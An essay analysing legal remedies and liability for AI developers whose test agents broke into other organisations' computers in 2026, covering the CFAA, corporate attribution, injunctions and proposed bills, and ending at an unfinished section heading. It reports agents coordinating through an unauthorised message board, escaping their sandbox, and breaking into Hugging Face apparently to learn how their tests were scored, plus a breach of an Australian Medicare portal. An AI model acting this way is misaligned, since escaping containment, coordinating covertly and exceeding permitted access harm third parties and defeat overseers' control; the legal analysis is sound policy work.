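# Remedies Against Companies Whose AI Agents Break Into Other People's Computers

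## What happened in 2026, and what are remedies for?

In 2026 the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that AI systems they were training or testing had entered other organisations' computers without permission. Nobody at the companies had told the systems to do so. A remedy is a measure that a court or authority can order, or agree with a company, after a violation. Courts, prosecutors and regulators have long used remedies such as fines, injunctions, outside monitors and compulsory audits against companies that pollute rivers, fix prices or bribe foreign officials. How well these remedies fit the new cases depends a good deal on who noticed the break-ins, how late they noticed, and what damage the break-ins did.

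The systems in question are autonomous agents, which pursue a task through many steps on computers without a person approving each step. That feature matters for the law, and it is narrower than the definition in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which describes AI agents as systems that accomplish tasks by autonomously interacting with the world. A chatbot that drafts an email leaves the user to send it, whereas an agent can find the address, write and send the email, read the reply and act on it, and a person may see only the end result.

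Developers often run agents in a sandbox, a closed test environment that should keep an agent away from outside systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions a model chooses but restrict what code it can run and whether its actions can affect the outside world. In its first statement on the July incident, OpenAI (2026) explained that when it tests how well a model can hack, it removes the filters that stop its public models from doing such high-risk work, so that it can measure the most the model can do. Protection then depends almost entirely on the sandbox and whoever is monitoring the test.

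### The break-ins

The first case to become public was an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and datasets. In early July, OpenAI was testing several models on very hard hacking exercises. Agents that should have been working alone found a way to leave one another messages, escaped their sandbox onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to learn how the exercises were scored. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, dates the height of the attack to 11–13 July. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models that investigated at OpenAI's request, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board, 700 of which went on to take part in the attack. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, and the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil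 Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day, according to Forlini, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to the agents' activity, and on 20 July they connected it to Hugging Face, nine days after the agents had first run commands on Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI disclosed the connection on 21 July. The California Attorney General, however, alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. In both accounts, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. In late May, a team at OpenAI had already seen an agent using a message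 board and instances of forbidden internet access, but OpenAI says the significance of this was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials (the passwords and keys that its services use). The company found no tampering with the models and datasets that its users rely on. It had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire outside investigators, and it reported the incident to law enforcement. OpenAI later added that the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and had copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI also reported, in an update on 28 July, that the agents had used four accounts on four other online services.

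The Australian case happened earlier but came to light later. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get unpublished data from one Australian government body, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The breach took place on 19 June, Australian time, though the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, at first gave the date as 18 July. OpenAI's security team had recorded it internally by 12 August, after going back through billions of past runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed a public tip-off address run by the agency responsible for Medicare, where the message sat unread for almost a day and a half. The prime minister's office learned of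 the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

The agent read parts of the portal's internal files and settings and created a small test file on the server. In its email, quoted by Information Age, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials. The government closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), and the deputy prime minister described the information as "not particularly sensitive". Albanese later called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government's inquiry, the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber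 incident* by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's notice inadequate. It considered the incident less important for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about the country's preparedness.

After the Hugging Face news, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and disclosed on 30 July that it had found three incidents in which its Claude models entered real organisations' systems. The incidents involved six runs, four of which hit the same organisation. The models were doing hacking exercises against made-up companies, in an environment that an outside contractor had mistakenly left connected to the internet. The search missed a fourth and older case, from January 2026, which Anthropic found about seven months later, in August, while gathering records to share with METR. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company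 then widened its search to 481 million records and found no others.

Less is on record about how these four cases affected their victims. The security-alert site OffSeq reports, second-hand, that in the January case the model retrieved stored passwords, changed account settings and reached personal data. If that is right, the intrusion was in one respect worse than the Medicare breach, though it drew far less attention. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions one further case, separate from the four. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on 4 August that a Claude model had taken a series of unauthorised actions online during the institute's own testing. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

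Meta and Google have disclosed similar cases, Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*. Meta said that a "misconfiguration" during testing let a model reach the internet and hack another company. Tucker does not say who the victim was in either case, when the break-in happened or how much damage it did, so neither case helps much in deciding what a remedy should repair.

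The total may be higher. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although losing control of an agent doesn't necessarily involve breaking into someone else's computer. In the better-documented cases, only Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. The Australian government learned of its breach from OpenAI, and Anthropic's cases were found in the company's own records. Authorities will therefore often depend on a company to report what happened before they can act against it. If a remedy were harsh enough to make companies stop searching their records, authorities would lose their main source of information.

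Ordinary criminal law already covers people who deliberately hack with an AI agent, as it does those who use any other tool. Tucker notes that the White House cited the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, in an order telling prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to enter computers illegally. The FBI director told Congress that the bureau should go after people who create models intending to commit a crime. None of the 2026 cases involves anyone who used an agent to hack on purpose. The companies say they intended nothing of the kind, and no evidence has emerged that they did, so it is hard to say which law, if any, they broke.

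### Compensating, punishing, stopping, reforming

A remedy can serve four aims. It can compensate the victim, punish the company to deter it and others from doing the same again, stop conduct that is continuing or about to resume, and reform the company by changing how its people work. A single order often serves more than one of these aims, but they should be assessed separately because success at one is no evidence of success at another. For example, a company can pay for every server it damaged and then run the same test again.

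Compensation looks particularly weak as a remedy here. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, points out that Hugging Face did not sue. It partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage, which was the rational course for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. It may also have recovered its losses privately, but outsiders cannot tell. Even a victim with every reason to sue can claim only for the loss it suffered, and in the Medicare case that loss seems to have been small. The Australian government was alarmed instead by the harm a similar agent might do elsewhere, for which nobody can collect damages.

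Who brings the case also affects what must be proved and what can follow. In a civil action, a victim, or a public official acting for the public, sues the company and must show that its claims are more likely true than not. The court can then award money or give orders about future conduct, and in some suits by officials it can also impose civil penalties. California's suit against OpenAI is a civil action. In a criminal case, a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, usually including mens rea, the state of mind (such as intent, knowledge or recklessness) that the crime requires. In Slabe's view, meeting this heavier burden achieves something that damages cannot, because a conviction publicly condemns the company and can support orders that withdraw a model or place the company under supervision.

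Regulatory action enforces duties that a law sets in advance, such as reporting incidents or letting inspectors in. An agency can check whether a company has met these duties and penalise it if not, without waiting for a victim. The agency often does not need to show what anyone at the company was thinking, since a missed reporting deadline is a breach whatever the reason. But it cannot enforce a duty that has not yet been written into law. Australia had no dedicated AI safety regulator when the Medicare breach occurred. Information Age reports that the government now plans one, with power to penalise AI companies that breach safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify it rapidly of incidents. The routes can be used together. The CFAA, for example, carries criminal penalties and also gives victims a right to sue.

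The remedies can be grouped roughly by aim. Damages are money a court awards to compensate a victim for its loss. Criminal fines and civil penalties punish and deter. Disgorgement also punishes and deters, by making a company give up what it gained from a violation. For an AI company, that can mean deleting a model built through the violation.

Three remedies mainly serve to stop the conduct. A deployment injunction is a court order that forbids a company to run an agent, internally or for customers, or sets conditions on running it. Abatement is an order to remove a public nuisance, which is a continuing danger to the public. Limits on computing power or model access would go further and keep the company from the machines or trained models it needs to run agents at all.

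The rest are meant mainly to reform the company. A monitor is an independent outsider who works inside a company for a fixed term, checking and reporting on its reforms. A technical committee is a small group of engineers with a narrower job, which is to check the company's software for the parties to a court judgment. Under corporate probation, a judge supervises a convicted company for a period and can punish it for breaching set conditions. A deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) is meant to bring about reform without a conviction. Prosecutors file charges but drop them if the company pays, cooperates and changes its ways. A mandatory audit is an outside check of a company's practices that a law, order or agreement requires, and it can take place before or after anything has gone wrong.

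Measures this different can be compared by asking whether each changes a decision that people make before the agent runs. The timing matters because the attack on Hugging Face was over within days, and no court, prosecutor or agency could have intervened in that time, even if it had known about the attack. By the time an authority acts, it can influence only decisions about the next run: whether to do the test at all, which safeguards to switch off, how tightly to seal the sandbox, who watches and who may stop it.

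In the first week of July, OpenAI had to decide whether to restart its hacking tests after its agents overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. The security team opened an incident, closed the weaknesses it had found and rebuilt the service, and the company restarted the tests. Within days the agents had broken into Hugging Face. The threat of a larger fine might have made the people in charge more cautious that week, but they did not understand what their colleagues had seen in May. To change their decision, a remedy would have had to get that information to them before they restarted the tests.

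## When an agent breaks in, who has broken the law?

A court can impose a remedy only on a company that has broken a law or is about to, and lawyers disagree about whether any of the four developers has broken one. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, described the difficulty to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. According to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), he suggested that the long reports on the Hugging Face attack would read like an indictment containing the defendant's own confession if the words "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

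The substitution matters because a crime usually requires both an act and a guilty state of mind. Here the agents did the acts, but the law does not treat software as a person with a mind. As far as anyone knows, none of the staff who started the agents meant to enter an outsider's computer.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The obvious law to try is the CFAA (18 U.S.C. § 1030). It protects almost any computer connected to the internet, including one abroad if its use affects American commerce or communications, so it may cover even the Australian Medicare portal. The easiest element to prove is that the access was without authorization. Hugging Face had not let OpenAI's agents in, and the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not agreed to take part in a hacking exercise.

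The state of mind is much harder. It differs from one subsection to the next:

| Subsection | What the defendant must do, and in what state of mind | What must result |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentionally access a computer without authorization | The defendant obtains information |
| (a)(4) | Knowingly access it without authorization, intending to defraud | The access furthers the fraud and yields something of value |
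| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly send code or commands, intending to cause damage | Damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access it without authorization | Damage, which the defendant causes recklessly |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access it without authorization | Damage and loss, whatever the defendant thought about them |

OpenAI's staff intended their agents to attack practice targets inside a sandbox, not to enter Hugging Face. Without intent to enter Hugging Face, an offence in any row of the table is hard to establish. Johnson reports that the Justice Department's policy on CFAA cases also requires prosecutors to be ready to show that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorized.

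Leonard Bailey, who once headed the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not turn to a CFAA charge under the current statute. He was also unsure that an amendment would help, since such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral.

In *AI Gone Rogue*, the defence lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) see more risk for the companies than Bailey does, relying on subsection (a)(5)(B), which mentions recklessness. OpenAI told a very capable model to exploit software flaws, deliberately turned off its safeguards, and left one link to the outside world through another company's software. A prosecutor or a victim could argue that this was reckless disregard of a known risk.

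Deliberately turning off an agent's safeguards does not by itself satisfy (a)(5)(B), because the access must be intentional. The word "recklessly" in that provision describes only how the defendant caused the damage, and someone who turns off a safeguard does not necessarily intend to enter a stranger's computer.

The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite don't close this gap. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers. He had not meant to do any damage, but he had written the program to get into other people's computers, and an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. In Bowen v. Porsche Cars (2021), a federal court found that a car owner had adequately alleged intent under the CFAA after a remote software update caused damage. Porsche had not intended the damage, but it had chosen to send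 the update. In both cases a person had decided that the software should reach someone else's computer, and no one at OpenAI or Anthropic seems to have decided that.

Recklessness would matter more under a law that did not also require intentional access. Even then, prosecutors would need strong evidence that the defendant had been warned. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for legal practitioners that predates the July attack, compares several cases. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in one of its Pinto cars killed three people. They argued that executives had known of the flaw and put savings first, but the jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but did charge the distracted backup driver. But a California jury convicted Marjorie Knoller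 of second-degree murder after her dogs killed a neighbour. She had ignored repeated warnings and about 30 earlier incidents in which the dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs.

OpenAI's position in early July looks closer to Ford's than to Knoller's. There had been only a few warnings, and according to the company, the people who restarted the tests did not understand what their colleagues had seen in May.

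The law may treat the next break-in differently. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the organisation whose agents caused the first incident could plead that it did not know they might do this. After a second, third or fourth incident, he argues, another is at the very least "knowing". The dates limit how far back this argument applies. Anthropic's January case and OpenAI's Medicare breach both came before the attack on Hugging Face, but neither company had noticed its own incident by then. Since late July, no developer can plead that it did not know agents might break into other people's computers.

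A developer may already know that agents sometimes break in without knowing that a particular agent will. In Anthropic's first search, six of 141,006 runs had entered real systems, roughly one in 23,500. A company that repeated those runs under the same conditions could expect a few more break-ins, and criminal law often treats people as knowingly causing a result if they are practically certain it will happen. But the company could also truthfully say that it expected each run to stay inside the sandbox. Cohen and colleagues note that no court has yet addressed how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. Kajunju's argument is strongest against a company that has found the cause of a break-in and reruns the same test without fixing it.

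A court can treat a company as knowing a fact that it deliberately avoided confirming. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) sets out this doctrine, called wilful blindness, for corporate clients. Under the Supreme Court's test in Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), the defendant must have believed that the fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A developer could meet that test if it stopped searching its agents' records for fear of what it might find, but not if its teams merely failed to talk to one another. The doctrine therefore gives companies some reason to keep searching, although it only substitutes for knowledge, and the CFAA mostly requires intent.

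Alston & Bird considers a break-in harder to prosecute when nobody anticipated it than when a user ordered it or gave the agent vague instructions that made it foreseeable. The firm adds that ignored warnings, disabled safety controls or excessive permissions could change the analysis. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise companies to document each decision to reduce a safeguard, including the risks, the containment measures and who approved it, because such a record can be an effective defence. This is one of the few ways the current CFAA might affect decisions before an agent runs. Whether it would improve containment or only record-keeping would depend on who has to approve those decisions.

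Section 1030(g) lets victims sue for compensation and for an injunction. They must still prove a violation of the Act, which again raises the problem of intention. In most business cases they must also show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring systems counts towards that sum, so Hugging Face, which rebuilt machines and hired investigators, would probably reach it.

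A less familiar sentence in section 1030(g) may be a bigger obstacle. It bars suits under the Act for the negligent design or manufacture of software, hardware or firmware. Congress added it in 2001, long before anyone ran autonomous agents, but the bar would still apply to a victim who argued only that OpenAI had built its agents carelessly.

### Whose act, and whose state of mind?

A company can act and think only through others. Each legal system therefore has rules of attribution, which determine whose acts and states of mind count as the company's own.

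Under American law, a company is criminally liable for crimes that its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit, as Just Security explains. Lawyers call this respondeat superior, "let the master answer". In New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States (1909), the Supreme Court held a railroad criminally responsible for illegal rebates to favoured customers. The rule can apply even when the employee disobeyed orders. In 1972 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Hilton Hotels although its purchasing agent had gone against company policy. If the law treated an AI agent as an employee, telling it not to hack would not protect the company from liability.

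The law does not treat an AI agent as an employee, however, and the rules for employees would be hard to apply if it did. Just Security notes that a court would have to decide whether the AI had acted within the scope of its "employment" and for the company's benefit. OpenAI's agents were apparently trying to cheat on a test that OpenAI was running, so the break-in is hard to describe as benefiting the company. A prosecutor could reply that the agents were still trying to complete the task OpenAI had set them.

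Prosecutors could instead attribute to the company what its human employees did and knew. Some courts have treated a company as knowing the sum of what its employees knew, as an appeals court did with a bank in United States v. Bank of New England (1987). Under that approach, OpenAI knew in July what one of its teams had seen in May, even if nobody had told the people in charge. But combining the employees' knowledge does not create an intention to break in if none of them had one.

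The English rule is narrower, although Parliament has recently widened it. As Slabe describes it, a company is liable only for the acts of senior managers acting within the powers of their position. An AI agent is not a manager. A senior manager may well have approved the test, but approving a test in a sandbox is not itself hacking.

Australia's federal Criminal Code makes it easier to attribute fault to the organisation as a whole. A prosecutor can prove a company's state of mind by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. "Culture" includes policies and practices as well as attitudes. Evidence that a developer habitually restarted tests without explaining the last failure might therefore be relevant. Under the English rule, a prosecutor would have to find a guilty manager.

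But the culture rule covers only the state of mind. The Code still requires an employee, officer or agent of the company to have committed the physical act, and "agent" there has its older legal meaning of someone with authority to act for another. A court would have to stretch the word to cover software. Under all three systems, prosecutors can identify people whose conduct counts as the company's, but none of those people carried out the conduct that looks most like hacking.

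### California's two statutes

California's hacking law, Penal Code section 502, suits these cases better in one respect. Among other things, it covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses "or causes to be accessed" a computer, and a company that starts an agent is closer to causing access than to accessing the computer itself. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under the section, and a computer's owner who has suffered damage or loss can sue for compensation and an injunction. But because the law requires the company to have acted knowingly, a plaintiff would again have to show what people at the company knew when the agent ran.

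A second statute, Civil Code section 1714.46, has applied since the start of 2026. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a defendant that developed, modified or used the system cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Alston & Bird sees the statute as part of a wider reluctance among legislators to let companies escape responsibility this way. The statute applies only to civil cases and does not change federal criminal law.

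Section 1714.46 takes away a defence but does not create a violation, so the victim must still prove each part of its claim. The company can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that it could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame. In a claim under section 502, the new rule stops OpenAI from blaming the agent, but it does not establish that anyone at OpenAI knew of the access.

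Section 1714.46 should help more in an ordinary negligence claim, where the victim needs to show only that the company failed to take reasonable care and that harm followed. Without the section, a developer might have argued that the agent's independent decision broke the causal link between the developer's carelessness and the damage.

### Three proposed repairs

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor, would change the rule for attributing acts to companies. According to Slabe, Diamantis argues that the law should stop assuming that companies act only through people, because they no longer do. If a company controls an AI and gains from its work, courts should treat the AI's acts as the company's own. Courts would infer the guilty state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct. The change would allow all existing corporate crimes to apply to AI conduct, without a new offence for each kind of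 harm.

Slabe raises three objections. First, under a rule of attribution the company's precautions would not matter, so a careful developer would be as guilty as a careless one. Second, a pattern of harmful conduct may be hard to prove, and METR has described how complex and costly such an investigation would be. Third, prosecutors would still have to fit the behaviour of software to the elements of crimes that legislators wrote for people.

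The 2026 cases support the second objection. About 700 agents worked together in a single attack on Hugging Face, and it is unclear whether a court would count one event or hundreds. Anthropic's six runs were a tiny fraction of its total, and four of them hit the same organisation. Diamantis's test of control is uncertain too, since the company had lost control of its agents by the time they did the damage. A court could avoid this problem by asking whether the company had control when it started the run, which is also when a rule could still influence what the company does.

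Slabe proposes a failure-to-prevent offence, which a company commits when someone acting for it does a listed wrong, unless the company took reasonable precautions. Britain already has such offences for bribery, tax evasion and fraud. His model is section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, under which prosecutors must prove that a person associated with a large organisation committed fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation is then guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

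Under Slabe's proposal for AI, prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant developed and deployed an AI system, and that the system's conduct caused harm above a set threshold. Running the system internally would count as deployment. Prosecutors would not have to prove what the AI or any employee intended. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. It would bear this burden because it holds the evidence.

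At a trial over the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI would have to explain why it thought its sandbox was secure enough, who was monitoring the tests, and why it restarted them after the outage. A company that expected to answer those questions in public would have good reason to ask them before each test.

The proposal has gaps, however. The Medicare breach might fall below the harm threshold, although it led a government to rethink its defences. Another gap appears in the case that the UK AI Security Institute reported, in which the institute was running a model that Anthropic had developed. If the model was not yet public, arguably only the institute had deployed it, so neither organisation had both developed and deployed it.

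There is also no agreed standard yet for reasonable precautions when testing an agent that can hack. The British government published guidance on fraud prevention before the fraud offence took effect. Developers would need similar guidance, or they would learn the standard only from the first trial.

Slabe argues that the idea has some precedent in American law. The Supreme Court has upheld convictions of senior officers for violations they neither committed nor knew about, though an officer who was powerless to prevent the violation has a defence. Congress has also made it a crime for a bank to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, and TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024 centred on that failure. The banking offence requires prosecutors to prove wilfulness, however, whereas Slabe's version would require them to prove much less.

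The third repair is a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the CFAA. According to the fullest summary, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill sets separate rules for operators and developers, each with criminal and civil liability. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss. A developer would be liable if it failed to put in place reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

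Hawley's own description requires a higher degree of fault. In Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), he speaks of AI firms being liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness means consciously running a risk, whereas "should have known" is a negligence standard and can apply to a company that never thought about the risk. The final text's choice of standard would matter a great deal, particularly for criminal charges.

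In the Hugging Face case, that distinction might not decide the outcome. OpenAI knew its models could hack, because it was testing how well they could do it. The developer rule would therefore depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. The operator rule would add little, because it also depends on what the company knew the agent would do. The bill handles the UK institute's case better than Slabe's offence would, since it treats the developer and the operator separately. But unless the bill shifts the burden of proof, prosecutors would have to show beyond reasonable doubt that the safeguards were inadequate, using evidence held mostly by the company.

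Sources differ on whether the bill had been introduced, but it was not law at that point. Hawley's press release of 1 October, carried by Targeted News Service, says the senators "announced" it. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, writes of plans to introduce it, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the senators have introduced it.

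Neither Slabe's offence nor the criminal part of the bill could apply to break-ins that have already happened, because the US Constitution forbids Congress to punish people for acts that were not crimes when they did them. If courts adopted Diamantis's rule on their own, a company could similarly object that it had no fair warning.

### Strict liability as a civil alternative

Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, would avoid the question of fault. In Slabe's summary, Weil treats developing the most advanced AI as the same kind of dangerous activity as keeping wild animals. Someone who keeps a tiger must pay for the harm it does, however strong the cage was. Under this rule, called strict liability, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to compensate victims for the damage their agents caused, and courts would not need to examine the sandbox.

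Others would limit the rule to more serious harm. LawAI, a research institute, recommends it for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to LaCasse, Ohm would apply it to serious injuries or deaths from AI-related cyber incidents. None of the documented break-ins injured anyone, so Ohm's version would not have covered them, and LawAI's probably would not have either.

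Slabe is sympathetic to strict liability as a way to compensate victims, but he resists it in criminal law. The Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties, and convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation that a conviction expresses. He also thinks the comparison with other dangerous activities is imperfect. Transporting nuclear waste serves one purpose, so deterring some of it does society little harm, whereas AI has many beneficial uses.

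Weil's rule does have one clear advantage over a standard of reasonable care. A court may be unable to tell whether a developer should have run a risky test at all, rather than run it more carefully. A developer that must pay for all the harm has a reason to weigh that choice itself. But the incentive is only as large as the damages it expects to pay. The cost of rebuilding dozens of servers is unlikely to trouble OpenAI, and it doesn't reflect the harm the same agents might have done in a hospital's network. Weil has elsewhere argued for punitive damages in such cases, so that a company pays for the larger harm it risked as well as the smaller harm it caused. Without something like that, strict liability would compensate victims of the 2026 break-ins but do little to change how anyone tests agents.

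Victims may not need a new rule in every case. *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026) quotes Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has brought several suits against AI companies and who believes that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can address much of the problem. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has nonetheless drafted a CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. This matters for the owner of a hacked server, who has usually bought nothing from the developer and has no contract to rely on.

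### Who can bring a case?

Victims have the most direct claim but weak reasons to pursue it. Slabe infers that Hugging Face decided not to sue for commercial reasons. The company could still change its mind, because a victim generally has two years to sue under the CFAA. Other victims may not know they have a claim. Cohen and colleagues note that two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure had not detected the activity themselves.

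Federal prosecutors have the widest powers. Cohen and colleagues think that Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which calls for pursuing AI-enabled hacking, increases the risk for companies that test agents with reduced safeguards. But the order does not expand the CFAA, as Alston & Bird points out, so the problem of intention remains.

The Justice Department's earlier statements also suggest caution. Just Security reports that in August 2025 the acting head of the department's criminal division said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was speaking about digital assets and developers whose tools other people misuse, so his statement doesn't quite fit a company that runs its own agents.

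No criminal charge over these break-ins appears in accounts published up to early October. As of 30 July, Alston & Bird knew of no CFAA prosecution for autonomous hacking by an AI agent. Slabe wrote at the end of August that no criminal court could hear the evidence about the companies' precautions, and on 2 October Johnson still treated charges as hypothetical.

Regulators struggle instead to find a duty that the companies breached. Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that arguably none of the new state AI laws had required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, could treat the break-ins as an unfair or deceptive business practice, as Ohm suggested to the senators. It would then not need to prove an intention to hack. But the agency can generally seek civil penalties only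 when a company has broken an existing rule or order, so its first case might end with an order about future conduct but no fine.

State attorneys general have acted fastest. Fifteen states demanded records and tighter controls from OpenAI, and on 24 August Alabama subpoenaed the company under its consumer-protection laws. These laws let a state demand documents before deciding whether to sue, which is useful when the company holds nearly all the evidence. They also focus on what the company did and what it told the public about its safeguards, rather than on what the agent was thinking. California has sued, asking a court to impose penalties and order changes in how OpenAI operates.

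## Can a court order a company to stop running an agent?

In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered the AI company Perplexity to keep its AI agent out of Amazon's computers. An appeals court cancelled the order five months later. The order was an injunction, which requires a party to do something or stop doing it, under threat of punishment. Judges grant injunctions under rules much older than AI, and those rules largely determine what limits an injunction could place on how OpenAI or another developer deploys an agent.

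### The tests a plaintiff must meet

A judge can grant a preliminary injunction before deciding who is right, to keep the situation from changing until the trial, which may be years away. If the plaintiff wins, the judge can grant a permanent injunction.

Federal courts decide whether to grant a preliminary injunction using the test from Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council (2008). The plaintiff must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order is in the public interest. Harm is irreparable if money paid later cannot put it right. In Winter, environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because the noise might injure whales. The Supreme Court held that irreparable harm must be likely, not just possible as the lower courts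 had ruled. It lifted the two restrictions that the Navy contested, mainly because it gave great weight to the need for realistic training.

Winning at trial does not guarantee a permanent injunction either. In eBay v. MercExchange (2006), the Supreme Court rejected the appeals court's general practice of granting injunctions to patent owners who had proved infringement. It held that a winning plaintiff must still show that it has suffered irreparable injury, that damages would not be enough, that the balance of hardships favours an order, and that the order would not harm the public interest.

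A victim such as Hugging Face would have difficulty meeting parts of these tests. Damages can cover the cost of rebuilding servers. An injunction is meant to prevent future break-ins, and when a defendant has already stopped, the Supreme Court requires a real danger that it will start again (United States v. W. T. Grant, 1953). OpenAI would answer that it has strengthened its safeguards since July. Hugging Face could point to OpenAI's other incidents, but most of them affected somebody else's computers. Hugging Face would have to persuade a judge that the agents were likely to break into its own again.

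A public official who sues in California's own courts has an easier task. When deciding whether to issue an order before trial, state judges ordinarily consider how likely the plaintiff is to win and which side would suffer more in the meantime from a wrong decision. In IT Corp. v. County of Imperial (1983), a dispute over a hazardous-waste site, the state's supreme court held that if a government is enforcing a law that expressly allows injunctions and shows a reasonable probability of winning, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm, and the judge must then compare the actual harms on both sides.

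In 2020 this rule helped California and three of its cities win a preliminary injunction against Uber and Lyft under the Unfair Competition Law, the same statute the state now uses against OpenAI. The order required the companies to stop treating their drivers as independent contractors, which would have meant rebuilding their businesses. An appeals court upheld it that October. The companies never had to comply, because voters exempted them from the underlying employment rule less than two weeks later.

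### What happens if the company disobeys

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(d) requires a judge who issues an injunction to describe the forbidden or required acts in reasonable detail, without referring the reader to another document. California courts also require clear terms. Judges are wary of orders that only repeat a statute, which lawyers call "obey the law" injunctions, because the defendant learns nothing from them and a later dispute over what the statute means can become a dispute over punishment for violating the order.

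A company that disobeys the order can be held in contempt of court. Federal judges use civil contempt to force a party to comply, for example with a fine that grows every day until the company obeys, or to compensate the other side. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience and gives the defendant the protections of a criminal trial. A very large fine can require those protections even if the judge calls it civil. In United Mine Workers v. Bagwell (1994), the Supreme Court overturned $52 million in fines against a union that had broken a detailed state-court order during a strike, because the union had not had a jury trial.

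Federal civil contempt does not require proof that the defendant meant to disobey, but a California judge must find that the defendant could have obeyed the order and wilfully did not. The usual fine in California is at most $1,000 for each act. Public officials can also seek up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. These sums are trivial for a large AI developer, but a judge can also jail a person who refuses to do what an order requires, and hold them until they comply.

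The wording of an order therefore matters more than the size of the fine. Suppose a California judge ordered OpenAI not to enter other people's computers, and an agent then escaped during a test and broke into one. The state would have to prove that someone at OpenAI had wilfully disobeyed the order, much the same obstacle prosecutors face under the CFAA. If the judge had instead ordered staff to complete a specific check before every test, the state would need to prove only that they had knowingly skipped it.

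### Amazon's attempt to stop a shopping agent

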